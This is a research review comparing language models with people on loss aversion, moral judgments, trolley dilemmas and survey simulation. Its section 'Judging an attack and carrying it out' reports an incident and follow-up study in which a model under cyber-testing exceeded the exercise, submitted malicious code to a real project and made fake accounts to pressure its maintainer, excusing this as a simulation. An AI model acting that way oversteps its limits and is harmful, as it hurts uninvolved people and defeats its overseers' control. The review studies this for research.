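Researchers also disagree about whether people are loss averse on average. *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024) pooled 607 estimates from 150 articles and found a mean λ of 1.96. A smaller analysis by Walasek, Mullett and Stewart found 1.31. *Loss aversion (simply) does not materialize for smaller losses* (Zeif and Yechiam, 2022) attributes the high estimates partly to a common type of question list. Such a list might offer a $6 gain with losses rising from $2 to $7. Most of the losses are smaller than the gain, so someone who answers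 at random will look loss averse. The average λ was 1.59 on this list, 1.32 when the same lotteries came in random order, and 0.92 on a list with losses from $4 to $8. But the study did find loss aversion for stakes of about $100, with an average λ of 1.54.

Measured loss aversion also depends on who takes part, so there is no single human value for a model to match. Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues (2024), in *Looming Large or Seeming Small?*, offered people a coin toss to win $10 or lose $12. In a representative US sample, 60% accepted this bet, which loses money on average, compared with 28% of students, who have supplied much of the earlier evidence. By contrast, *Does exposure to losses intensify loss aversion?* (2026) found loss aversion (λ above 1) in 74% of the business owners and managers interviewed.

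### Four studies of copying

Yechiam and Tarabeih tested GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B, running 100 separate sessions per model in each condition. In the first study, the models were told about two invented currencies of equal value, Tenits and Tanas, and that people preferred one of them, for example choosing 11 Tenits over 12 Tanas. The models then chose between a sure amount in one currency and a lottery that paid either 10 Tenits or 10 Tanas. When the sure amount was also 10, the two options were worth the same, and in 37.5% of sessions the model followed the reported preference, taking the sure amount only when it was in the popular currency.

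Favouring the chosen currency could be sensible, since people might have a good reason for preferring it. The second study therefore described choices that reveal no preference, such as 12 Tenits over 11 Tanas. Anyone who values the currencies equally would choose the 12. Yet the models favoured the chosen currency about as strongly as before, and GPT-4o's written answers treated the choices as evidence of a preference in every session. Yechiam and Tarabeih call this illogical. However, their prompt also said that people "tend to treat them differently", which itself suggests a preference. They did not give the task to people, who might have reached the same conclusion as the models.

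The third study examined loss aversion. The models read about a fictitious experiment in which people could accept or refuse each of six coin-toss bets, with a gain of $6 and a loss between $2 and $7. In one version, the people were loss averse, and 75% refused to risk $6 to win $6. In the other, they were gain seeking, and 65% accepted that bet. The reported sample was either 43 or 10,583 people. The models then decided whether to accept the same six bets themselves.

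The fourth study used three real meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments. Brown and colleagues estimated λ at 1.96, Walasek, Mullett and Stewart at 1.31, and Yechiam and Zeif, who reanalyzed the Brown data, at 1.07. Yechiam is therefore a party to the dispute about loss aversion in people. Each prompt contained the abstract of one paper and an instruction to answer using only that information. In both models, λ was highest after the abstract that reported 1.96 and lowest after the one that reported 1.07.

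| Text in the prompt | GPT-4o's λ | Qwen's λ |
|---|---|---|
| Loss-averse people, sample of 10,583 | 1.26 | 1.74 |
| Loss-averse people, sample of 43 | 1.22 | 1.74 |
| Gain-seeking people, sample of 10,583 | 1.07 | 0.94 |
| Gain-seeking people, sample of 43 | 1.07 | 0.93 |
| Abstract reporting λ = 1.96 | 1.79 | 1.17 |
| Abstract reporting λ = 1.07 | 1.04 | 1.05 |

When GPT-4o received the full papers instead of the abstracts, its λ was 1.52 with the paper by Brown and colleagues and 1.08 with the one by Yechiam and Zeif.

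These changes suggest imitation because the text about people varied while the model weights, lotteries and stakes stayed the same. A fixed tendency to overweight losses would have produced a similar λ in every condition. The models also weren't using the papers to make better choices. The paper by Brown and colleagues describes loss aversion as a disproportionate distaste for losses, which is a reason to avoid being loss averse, but GPT-4o became more loss averse after reading it.

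In the third study, Qwen may have simply repeated the answer most people gave to each lottery in the report, without weighing losses against gains. In the loss-averse report, most people refused to risk $4, while about half accepted a risk of $3. A model that accepts $3 and refuses $4 has a λ of 1.75, almost exactly Qwen's average for that report. In the gain-seeking report, most people accepted a risk of $6 and refused $7, which gives a λ of 0.93, also close to Qwen's average for that report.

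Sample size made no reliable difference, even though a 60–40 split among 43 people could easily be chance. Yechiam and Tarabeih take this as a sign of shallow copying. But people also tend to neglect sample size, as in the hospital problem, so this result does not distinguish the models from people.

### How expected value limits the copying

The models copied people less when it meant accepting a lower *expected value*, the average payoff over many repetitions. In the currency study, the share of sessions that followed the popular currency fell from 37.5% to 17.0% when the sure payment was 5, half the expected value of the lottery.

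With the coin tosses, the reports affected GPT-4o's choices more when the possible loss was $5 than when it was $6. Refusing to risk $5 to win $6 gives up only 50 cents on average. Refusing to risk $6 to win $6 gives up nothing on average, so GPT-4o might have been expected to copy people most on that even bet. Yechiam and Tarabeih suggest that GPT-4o was already inclined to refuse it, so the reports had less room to change its choice. When GPT-4o decided on all the lotteries together instead of one at a time, the reports affected its choice only on the even bet.

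GPT-4o sometimes copied the reported loss aversion even when this conflicted with maximizing expected value. After the abstract that reported a λ of 1.96, its average λ was 1.79, close to that of someone who refuses to risk $4 to win $6, a bet worth $1 on average. The instruction to use only the abstract may have contributed, because a model could take it as a request to answer as the people in the paper would.

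### From the prompt to the training data

The four studies show that models can copy a bias from the prompt. They don't show that models' ordinary biases came from copying reports in the training data, because a prompt, unlike training, doesn't change a model's weights.

With no paper in the prompt, the models also showed little loss aversion. GPT-4o's λ was 1.09, close to the 1.10 scored by someone who accepts every favourable bet and refuses the even one, and Qwen leaned slightly towards gain seeking. The training data of both models probably included many statements that losses weigh about twice as much as gains. If those statements had the same effect as the abstracts, GPT-4o at least should have been strongly loss averse with no abstract in the prompt. Post-training may have removed such a tendency, as it seems to have done with other textbook errors, but Yechiam and Tarabeih did not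 test base models. A direct test would be to train two otherwise identical models, one with reports of loss aversion and one without, and compare their choices with no report in the prompt.

Newer models are not consistently loss averse either. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) estimated λ values from 0.88 to 1.59 across nine models. Five, including GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.3, accepted at least 94% of gambles that had a higher expected value than the sure option. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found a λ of about 1 for reasoning versions of Qwen3. People also have a λ near 1 on Zeif and Yechiam's balanced list of small stakes, but a model can produce that value just by calculating expected values correctly.

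### A model trained only on arithmetic

Human-like patterns of choice can also arise without any reports about people. In *Language Models Trained to do Arithmetic Predict Human Risky and Intertemporal Choice*, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2024) trained Arithmetic-GPT, a transformer with about 10 million parameters (the Qwen model has 72 billion), on a million equations and no ordinary text. Some equations, such as 0.5 × 100 = 50, calculate the expected value of a gamble. Others, such as 0.8 × 1 + 0.8² × 10 = 7.2, calculate the present value of delayed payments, which count for less the later they arrive.

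Zhu and colleagues chose the numbers to resemble the ones people encounter in everyday life. They based the probabilities on English phrases for likelihood, most of which express values near 0 or 1, and the amounts on debits from UK bank accounts, where small sums are much more common than large ones. For comparison, they trained other versions of the model on evenly spread numbers or on equations in which the sign of the answer was random.

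Zhu and colleagues gave Arithmetic-GPT the options as equations, recorded its internal activity, and fitted a regression from that activity to the share of people who had chosen each option. The model itself does not make choices. Although it was not trained on human choices, the regression was fitted to them. The table shows the percentage of variation in human choices that each regression explained on problems not used to fit it, for the largest dataset of each kind.

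| What the prediction was based on | Risky choices | Delayed choices |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic-GPT before training | 33.1% | 50.4% |
| Realistic numbers, random signs | 38.5% | 68.3% |
| Evenly spread numbers, correct answers | 56.4% | 81.5% |
| Realistic numbers, correct answers | 57.7% | 83.7% |
| Llama-3-70B's internal activity | 54.0% | 89.9% |
| A network trained directly on human choices | 62.3% | 84.9% |

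Prospect theory explained only 51.5% of the variation in risky choices even when fitted to all the data, but it has far fewer adjustable parameters than the regressions. Arithmetic-GPT came close to the network trained directly on human choices, whose performance gives a rough idea of how predictable the choices are.

Most of the improvement came from learning correct arithmetic. Realistic numbers added only 1.3 percentage points for risky choices and 2.2 for delayed ones. The model's representation of amounts is better evidence that realistic numbers matter. Zhu and colleagues reduced the model's internal activity for each amount to a single number and plotted the results. The curve resembled the value curve in prospect theory. It flattened as gains and losses grew and was steeper for losses, with a λ of 1.4. The versions trained on other numbers had fewer human-like distortions, as did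 Llama 3.

This suggests that people and models could resemble each other because both adapt to the same environment. If small sums are common, it helps to distinguish $5 from $10 more sharply than $205 from $210. Decision by sampling predicts something similar for people, because going from $5 to $10 passes more of the amounts they remember than going from $205 to $210. The flattening curve would then come from the distribution of everyday sums in both cases, even if people compare remembered amounts and the network does something quite different.

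The argument is weaker for loss aversion itself. Zhu and colleagues drew added and subtracted amounts from the same distribution, so the difference between debits and credits cannot explain why the curve was steeper for losses. The figure of 1.4 is also uncertain. The fitted curve bends slightly differently for gains and losses, and Brown, Imai and colleagues (2021) point out in an earlier version of their meta-analysis that λ depends on the unit of money when this happens.

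When Zhu and colleagues asked Llama 3 to choose between gambles, the probabilities of its answers explained only 14.2% of the variation in human choices. A regression on its internal activity for the same descriptions explained 66.2% when fitted to all the data. Llama 3 contained information that helped to predict people's choices but had little effect on its own choices. Fine-tuning on human choices may work partly by getting the model to use such information.

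## Moral dilemmas: matching judgments, rewording and conduct

One of the closest early matches between a language model and people came from moral judgment. In *Can AI language models replace human participants?* (2023), Dillion, Tandon and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to rate 464 short scenarios from five published papers on a scale from very immoral to very moral. The acts ranged from yelling at a server to saving someone from being hit by a car. The model's ratings correlated with the average human ratings at 0.95. One dataset allowed separate comparisons with men, women and different age groups, and every correlation was above 0.93. The same model, davinci-003, usually gave the intuitive but wrong answer to the bat-and-ball puzzles.

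Dillion and colleagues called their result an anecdote and suggested that morality might be an easy case because moral judgments depend heavily on a few features that a description usually makes obvious: an intentional act, the damage it causes, and a vulnerable victim. GPT-3.5 did worse where intuitions compete. People condemned coaches who rooted for the opposing team, but GPT-3.5 did not, and it judged killing enemies in war more harshly than people did.

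### What a correlation of averages hides

A correlation measures how closely two sets of ratings follow a straight line, regardless of their level or spread. If people on average rate three acts −2, 0 and 2, and a model rates them −4, 0 and 4, the correlation is 1, even though the model's ratings are twice as extreme. A later study by Matthew Grizzard's team, described in Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026), compared davinci-003 and GPT-4o with 940 people on 60 situations. The correlation was again high, but the models' ratings clearly differed from people's in 52 of the situations. The models tended to rate good and neutral acts as better than people did, and bad acts as worse.

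A high correlation can also come from an easy set of scenarios. Schröder and colleagues reused 30 of the 464 scenarios and found correlations between 0.97 and 0.99 for four models. But people's average rating of each act, on a scale from −4 to 4, was either above 2.3 or below −1.9. A rater that gave all the good acts one score and all the bad acts another would correlate at 0.99 with those averages. The results therefore show that the models could tell good acts from bad ones, but they give almost no evidence about whether the models could make finer distinctions. The full set probably had more acts with ratings near the middle of the scale, which would make it a harder test.

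Averages also hide disagreement between people. When people rated the execution of surrendering enemy troops, the mean was −2.49 and the standard deviation, a measure of spread, was 2.37. GPT-4o-mini gave −4 in all ten runs. Its standard deviation was below 0.3 on 29 of the 30 original scenarios, while the human figure was never below 1. Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2024), in *Diminished diversity-of-thought in a standard large language model*, found the same uniformity when they tried to replicate 14 psychology studies with davinci-003. Its answers to some questions varied so little between runs that they could not analyse six of the studies. They called this the "correct answer" effect, because the model answered matters of opinion as if they had one right answer. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) pairs 1,618 real dilemmas from an advice forum with the full distribution of human verdicts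 on each, to measure how closely models match the spread of human opinion.

The training text could also explain GPT-3.5's moral judgments. Dillion and colleagues checked that the model had not simply memorised the scenarios, but it could still have rated a new one by its resemblance to the many statements online that it is wrong to hit animals or abandon children.

### Changing the meaning with a few words

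Schröder and colleagues tested for this by changing the meaning of each of the 30 scenarios while keeping most of the words. They randomly assigned 374 people to rate either the original or the altered versions. The models rated both, ten times each.

| Change to the scenario | People's average | GPT-4o-mini's average |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting off an elder's beard to *shame* him → to *shave* him | −2.94 → 0.48 | −3.90 → −3.82 |
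| Campaigning to free *wrongfully* → *rightfully* convicted prisoners | 2.60 → −1.35 | 3.86 → 3.81 |
| Closing a lift on an elderly *neighbour* → an elderly *mosquito* | −2.36 → 1.22 | −3.47 → −3.28 |
| Setting traps to kill stray *cats* → *rats* | −2.78 → 1.24 | −3.96 → −1.59 |

Across all 30 scenarios, people's ratings moved by an average of 2.20 points, GPT-4o-mini's by 0.42 and GPT-3.5's by 0.75. Ratings from Llama 3.1 moved by 1.18, and ratings from Centaur, a version of Llama 3.1 fine-tuned on human choices, moved by 1.25. The fine-tuning had therefore done little to make the model respond to changes of meaning as people do.

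The correlations with people also fell, to between 0.46 and 0.64. Part of that fall occurred because people rated most of the altered acts nearer the middle of the scale, and a correlation drops when there is less variation to predict. The size of the shifts is better evidence because it doesn't depend on how much the ratings vary.

The result weakens Dillion and colleagues' explanation for the original match. Replacing the neighbour with a mosquito removes the vulnerable victim, and replacing "shame" with "shave" removes the damage. If GPT-4o-mini had based its ratings on those features, the ratings should have changed. Schröder and colleagues conclude that models generalise to text with similar words rather than similar meaning.

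The models may instead have taken the strange versions for typing errors. In one, a man stops his wife from leaving earth or interacting with aliens, and a model that has seen many typing errors might well read "shave" as "shame". The instructions warned that odd wording was not a mistake, and people followed them. But odd wording can't explain the results for the prisoner scenario, where both versions are ordinary sentences. All four models date from 2024 or earlier, or derive from one that does, and none is a reasoning model, so current models may do better.

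Models can also change their answers when a question is presented differently but means the same thing. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that relabelling two options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" changed models' moral choices. They argue that earlier conclusions about how well models agree with people are invalid because the way researchers presented the options distorted the answers.

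### Preferring inaction, and preferring "no"

People often judge harm they cause by acting as worse than the same harm they allow by doing nothing, a tendency psychologists call *omission bias*. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) found that this bias was stronger in language models. They gave 22 realistic dilemmas to 285 people from a representative US sample and to GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and the chat version of Llama 3.1. In thirteen dilemmas, the greater good conflicted with a moral rule, such as in deciding whether to allow medically assisted suicide. In the other nine, it conflicted with self-interest, such as in deciding whether to save water during a drought.

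In the first group, the models usually endorsed doing nothing, and did so more often than people did. In the second, they were more altruistic than people, but this also depended on which option required action. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives the example of someone who hates a job that helps many people. People chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required action. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it meant doing nothing.

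A preference for inaction is easy to confuse with a preference for answering no, since answering no to "Do you quit?" means staying. Cheung and colleagues separated the two in a second experiment, with 474 people, by also asking the reverse question, "Do you stay?" Someone who prefers inaction will answer no to the first question and yes to the second. A model that answers no to each question 70% of the time will choose to stay in 70% of cases under the first wording and 30% under the second. On average it has no preference for inaction, but its advice depends on how the user words the question.

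Most of the models showed both biases, and showed them again in a third experiment. That experiment included 491 people and used everyday dilemmas adapted from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they have behaved badly. The gap between the two wordings averaged 4.6 percentage points in people and ranged from 9.8 to 33.7 points in the models.

Cheung and colleagues looked for the source of these biases by comparing three versions of Llama 3.1. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) reports that the version tuned for chat showed both biases strongly, while the base model and Centaur showed neither. This is the reverse of the bat-and-ball result, where later training removed a human error. It is also evidence against imitation as the source of the models' omission bias, because a bias copied from human writing should already be present in the base model.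 Chat training may instead teach models to be cautious in general and to treat declining and leaving things alone as the safe replies, but the experiment did not test this. It also did not include base versions of GPT or Claude, so the evidence on training comes from one family of models.

The preference for "no" has turned out to be several effects. In a yes-or-no question, the verdict, the word that expresses it and the position of that word all change together. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, varied them independently in 1.35 million trials on twenty dilemmas, using ten recent models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families. The largest apparent yes–no biases came almost entirely from the word and its position. Several of the newest models instead preferred one verdict, whatever its word or position, although they looked consistent when Huang simply reversed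 the question. Asking for reasoning changed the mixture of biases but did not remove them.

Huang also let the models answer in their own words and had a separate model record the decision. These positions agreed well with ratings on a graded scale (typical correlation 0.87). So the models have fairly stable leanings on these dilemmas, and much of the instability comes from forcing them to answer in one word. That makes the comparison with people harder to interpret, because people and models can be sensitive to different parts of the same questionnaire.

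### Trolley problems and theories of moral judgment

Psychologists have long used *trolley problems* to study what moral judgments depend on. In the bystander version, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pulls a lever to divert it to a track where it will kill one. In the footbridge version, the only way to save the five is to push a large man into the trolley's path. In a related case, a surgeon can kill a healthy patient and use the organs to save five others. Each action kills one person and saves five, but people typically accept pulling the lever and reject pushing the man.

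One explanation, proposed by the psychologist Joshua Greene, is that the thought of harming someone with one's own hands sets off a strong emotional aversion, while the thought of pulling a lever does not. Another is that people apply rules, often without being able to state them. A leading candidate for such a rule is the *doctrine of double effect*, which may permit a harm that is a side effect of doing good but forbids using a harm as the means. The person on the side track dies as a side effect, but the man on the bridge is used to stop the trolley. A third possibility is that people weigh the outcomes and choose the one with fewer deaths, as utilitarian philosophers recommend. Greene's dual-process theory combines this slow weighing of outcomes with the fast emotional aversion.

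*Human Realignment* (Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kim, 2025) compared the answers of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the reasoning model o3-mini to 41 such dilemmas with existing data from people. The models sacrificed the smaller number in 64% of responses, compared with 52% for people. The match was worse than these averages suggest, because the models intervened about as often as people on only a few dilemmas. Some of the human data came from a website of absurd trolley problems, whose visitors may not be typical or entirely serious.

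Engel and colleagues then told the models which moral theory to follow. One instruction was to save as many lives as possible. Another treated human dignity as absolute and forbade trading lives, as German constitutional law does. A third allowed the models to balance dignity against the number of lives saved. The table shows how often two of the models intervened.

| Instruction | GPT-4 | o3-mini |
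|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 76% |
| Save as many lives as possible | 87% | 82% |
| Balance dignity and lives saved | 89% | 73% |
| Never trade one life for others | 70% | 13% |

GPT-4 still traded lives in most cases when explicitly told not to. The reasoning model obeyed that instruction but hardly reacted to the one about balancing. GPT-3.5 refused to choose in 69% of cases under the absolute rule against trading lives and in 80% under the balancing instruction. The published version of the study adds models from other companies, according to its abstract, as quoted in Roth's *Experimenting on the psychology of LLMs* (2026). Claude Sonnet 4.6 came closest to people, while Llama 4 Scout and Mistral Nemo had a strong utilitarian bias that instructions did little to change.

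Here the models intervened more than people did, while in the experiments by Cheung and colleagues they intervened less. Trolley problems state how many people will die on each side, and realistic dilemmas rarely do, so the models may count lives when a question gives the numbers and act cautiously when it doesn't. Neither study tested this explanation. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* found that ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet avoided causing direct personal harm, in some cases more than people did, which is another reason not to call the models utilitarian in general.

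In *A moral Turing test*, two versions of GPT-3.5 reproduced the contrast that led Greene to explain moral judgments by emotion. Like people, they accepted a sacrifice more readily when it was impersonal, such as pulling a lever, than when it required laying hands on the victim. This doesn't show that the models felt an aversion, because they could have learned the pattern from the writing of people who did. For the same reason, it isn't evidence against the emotional account of human judgment.

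The doctrine of double effect fits GPT-4 poorly. With no instruction about moral theory, GPT-4 pushed the man off the footbridge in about 6% of runs, abstained in half, and refused in most of the rest. Yet it consistently chose to cut up the healthy patient. Both victims are means to saving the five, so a model that applied the doctrine would have spared both. An aversion to hands-on harm doesn't explain the difference either, since surgery is at least as hands-on as a push. The footbridge is perhaps the most discussed case in the field, and GPT-4 may have learned a response to it that did not extend to the hospital case.

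According to Greene's theory, more deliberation should lead to more attention to outcomes. But the reasoning model o3-mini intervened about as often as GPT-4 overall, and it spared the healthy patient in 72% of uninstructed runs. The two models differ in many other ways, so this is only weak evidence that deliberation works differently in models than in people.

Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *Between Rules and Reality*, compare more directly what shifts the moral judgments of models and people. They added details known to shift human judgment to moral dilemmas, concerning the consequences, the emotions involved or the relationships between the people. These details made nearly all of the 22 models more willing to break a moral rule, but the kinds of detail that affected the models most were not the ones that affected people most. If models and people reached their judgments through the same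 steps, the same kinds of detail should have the most effect on both.

### Judging an attack and carrying it out

In all of these experiments, a model judges a described act. Like personality questionnaires, the experiments don't measure whether the model would behave accordingly. Dillion and colleagues warned that language models were ill-suited to studies of behaviour. Since 2023, however, models have begun to work as agents that run programs and use the internet, so researchers can now observe their conduct too.

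The most detailed comparison of the two followed an accident in July 2026. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 by having it try to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that the model had internet access and ran without its usual cyber safeguards. In nine of 43 runs, it went beyond the test and affected real people or organisations. In the worst case, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. No real-world harm resulted.

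The institute then replayed the situation in simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were only simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers behaved similarly, but to a lesser degree.

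The model attacked no less often when the institute told it that the target was a real person with no connection to the exercise, which suggests that the attacks did not depend on a belief that nobody would be hurt. The model might have disbelieved the statement, but that fits badly with its answers to direct questions. Those answers came from a separate exchange, however, and a judgment that a model can produce on request may have played no part in the computation that chose the attack. Llama 3 showed a similar separation between what it represented and what it chose when it was given gambles. Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but they also mentioned more often that they were being tested, so it is unclear whether their judgments had gained more influence over their actions.

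People also act against their own moral judgments. In the best-known version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments in the early 1960s, 26 of 40 people obeyed an experimenter's instructions to give a man in another room what they believed were electric shocks, up to the highest level. Many protested or trembled as they did it. Like the model, the participants had been given a task by someone else and carried on with it despite being able to recognise the harm. The model's weak arguments that its targets were simulated also resemble the excuses people make for doing what they had already decided to do.

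Milgram's participants obeyed less when the victim was harder to ignore. The share who obeyed to the end fell from 65% to 40% when the victim was in the same room, and to 30% when they had to press his hand onto a metal plate. The distress and the falling obedience are signs that participants' judgments were pushing them to disobey, even in many of those who obeyed. In the replays, by contrast, a sentence stating that the target was real did not reduce Mythos 5's attacks at all. The comparison is rough, because such a sentence is a much weaker reminder than a man in the same room.

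## Opinion surveys, personality questionnaires and digital twins

Pollsters, market researchers and social scientists have begun to use language models to answer questionnaires in place of people. They put a description of a person in the prompt, add the survey question with its answer options, and tell the model to answer as that person would. The description may be a few demographic facts, a long interview, or the person's answers to hundreds of other questions. Researchers often call a model with a detailed description of one real person a *digital twin*.

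A model's answers can match people's in their average, their spread, the relation between questions, or person by person. Suppose four people answer a question with 1, 2, 4 and 5 on a five-point scale, and each gives the same answer to a second question. A model that answers 3 every time matches the average on both questions but none of the spread. A model that answers 5, 4, 2 and 1 for the same four people on both questions matches the average, the spread and the relation between the questions, but is wrong about every person. A digital twin has to get each person's answers right, although a pollster may need only the average.

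### Simulated voters

Argyle and colleagues (2023) made the method well known with *Out of One, Many*. They gave GPT-3 short first-person descriptions of real participants in a US election survey, including each person's party and ideology, and had it complete a sentence about how that person voted. According to *AI-generated survey data*, a review of this research, the simulated votes correlated with the real ones at 0.90 to 0.94, but the method failed for independents. Party predicts American votes so well that a model can do well just by assuming that people vote for their own party, but that assumption doesn't help with independents.

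Bisbee and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT 3.5 rate, from 0 to 100, how warmly each simulated person felt towards various social and political groups. The average ratings were close to those of real people, but the individual ratings varied less. When the researchers used the simulated data to estimate how a person's characteristics relate to these feelings, 48% of the estimates were wrong, and some had the wrong direction. Small changes to the prompt altered the results, and so did running the same prompt again three months later.

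Too little variety in a model's answers can also exaggerate the differences between groups. If 60% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans support a policy, a model that always gives the most likely answer for each party will show 100% support among Democrats and 0% among Republicans. Drawing answers at random from the model's probabilities solves this only if the probabilities are accurate, and post-training tends to concentrate them on one answer. *AI-generated survey data* notes that Santurkar and colleagues (2023) found that training on human ratings made models' answers to opinion polls less like the public's.

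In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner raised the more basic objection that a model's answers may depend on the layout of a question rather than its content. They gave dozens of models multiple-choice questions from a large US census survey and found that many favoured a particular label or position, such as option A. When they corrected for this by shuffling the options, most models' answers were spread almost evenly across the options, whatever the question. An even spread most resembles the answers of the group whose members disagree most with each other, so a model can seem to represent one group better than another without having learned anything about either. The order of options also affects people, but usually much less.

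### Agents built from interviews

Models do use the content of a question when they know enough about the person. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,052 US adults, and an AI system interviewed each of them aloud for two hours about their life and their views on society. The transcripts averaged about 6,500 words. The participants also completed the General Social Survey (a long-running survey of American attitudes), a personality questionnaire, five economic games for real money and five published experiments. They repeated these tasks two weeks later. Park and colleagues then gave a model each person's transcript and had it predict that person's responses.

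The researchers asked participants to repeat the tasks because people don't always give the same answer twice, which limits how well any model can predict them. The first version of the study therefore divided each agent's accuracy by the person's own consistency. If an agent picks the person's answer 68% of the time, and the person repeats their own answers 80% of the time, the scaled score is 0.68/0.80, or 85%. The agents' 85% on the General Social Survey is a scaled score of this kind and, as *Identity from the Outside* (2026) points out, not the share of answers they got right. Agents given only demographic facts scored about 70%.

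The current version of the study uses Claude Opus 5.5 and gives unscaled figures. The right-hand column of the table shows these figures divided by the participants' consistency of 79.5%.

| Prediction based on | Answers correct | Scaled |
|---|---|---|
| The most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% | 75% |
| Demographic facts | 60.4% | 76% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |
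| The same, with a model fine-tuned on other participants | 75.2% | 95% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

Scaling makes scores look good even when a prediction uses no information about the individual. For example, giving everyone the most common answer scores 75%. A better measure of the interviews' value is how much of the gap between that baseline and people's own consistency they closed, which was about half. Interviews and survey answers together closed about two-thirds. Demographic facts added only one percentage point, which fits the Psych-201 result that giving a model a participant's age, gender and nationality barely improved its predictions.

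Park and colleagues found that the model used the interviews in two ways. Sometimes the answer was in the transcript, where it had come up in connection with another topic. In other cases the model combined what the person said with general knowledge, for example by inferring that a full-time student probably had no supervisor at work. The interviews contained the answer to about one question in ten and gave a basis for inferring it for about four in ten. Replacing the transcripts with bullet-point summaries lowered accuracy only from 69.4% to 68.7%, so accuracy depended more on the facts than on the person's way of talking. A student already knows whether they have a supervisor, while the model has to deduce it, so the two can reach the same answer by different steps.

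The extra information did not help with the economic games, in which people decided, for example, how much money to share with a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.27 with demographic facts and 0.29 with interviews and surveys. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28, and people's own choices differed by 0.21 after two weeks. The simulated choices were also too close to the ones that would earn the player the most money. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may capture the values people express but not how they act on them when money is at stake.

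Richer descriptions also reduced the other distortions but did not remove them. With demographic facts alone, the standard deviation of the simulated survey answers was 70% of the human value, and the simulations typically overestimated the effects in the five experiments by a factor of 8.2. With interviews and surveys, the figures were 87% and 4.9. The two errors are connected because Park and colleagues measured the effects with Cohen's d, which rises when the answers vary too little.

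### Digital twins and new questions

In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) tested whether detailed knowledge of a person helps with less familiar questions. They built twins of 1,784 people from each person's answers to more than 500 questions about their background, personality, abilities and economic preferences. The people and their twins then took part in 19 new studies on topics such as hiring algorithms, online privacy and the sharing of news. The team *pre-registered* (published in advance) 164 outcomes and its main measures of success, so it could not choose the most striking results afterwards.

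For each outcome, Peng and colleagues divided the difference between the person's answer and the twin's by the range of the scale, then subtracted the result from 1 to get the accuracy. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or 0.83. They also calculated the correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers, which shows whether people who gave higher answers tended to have twins that did too.

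| Information given to GPT-4.1 | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| None (random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| The question only | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Answers to more than 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Twins given hundreds of extra answers were not significantly more accurate than twins given only demographic facts, but their answers correlated better with those of the real people. Correlation ignores the overall level of the answers. Suppose two people with the same demographic profile answer 2 and 4. A model that knows only their demographics might predict 3 for both, and one that knows more might predict 3 and 5. Both models are off by one point each time, but only the second puts the two people in the right order. Even so, a correlation of 0.2 is weak, and Peng and colleagues compare it to the one between height and intelligence.

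The limits of the personal data may partly explain the twins' weak predictions. Peng and colleagues also trained a conventional prediction program on the same data, together with other participants' answers to the question it was predicting. Even after training on 650 participants, the program's correlation was below 0.29. The twins, which had seen nobody's answers to the new questions, did about as well as the program trained on 180 people. So the 500 personal answers contained only limited information about answers to the new questions, and GPT-4.1 used a fair part of it.

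After the planned comparisons, Peng and colleagues looked for patterns in the errors and described five distortions. The first is too little individuality, with the twins' answers varying less than people's in 154 of the 164 outcomes. The second is stereotyping. The twins' answers were closer to those of a model given only the person's demographics (an average difference of 0.132 on a scale from 0 to 1) than to those of a model given no information about the person (0.175) or to the person's own (0.252). Almost all the twins, for example, gave high school graduation as their father's highest level of education.

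The twins were also most accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views. In a fourth, ideological distortion, they expressed more trust in other people than their human counterparts did, and less worry about hiring algorithms and targeted advertising. Finally, their answers were too rational and too well informed, even though the model was prompted to allow for human limitations and biases.

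One exception to this last distortion suggests that the model was recalling published results. People tend to stay with the option they already have, which psychologists call the *default effect*. The twins showed a strong default effect in a well-known published experiment but not in a new one, although a general tendency to stick with defaults should have appeared in both. They also failed to show two other classic effects on choice, so the twins matched human irrationality best where the model could have read about the result.

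Other models did not improve the results much. Peng and colleagues tried GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and a version of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on the participants' earlier answers, but the original GPT-4.1 with its randomness turned off produced the best correlation, 0.232. They also tried Centaur, which might have had an advantage because it was trained on human choices, but it did worse than GPT-4.1. They suggest that Centaur may have done worse because it is built on an older Llama model, because of the format of the questions, or because these studies differ from its training data, but they left a thorough test for later.

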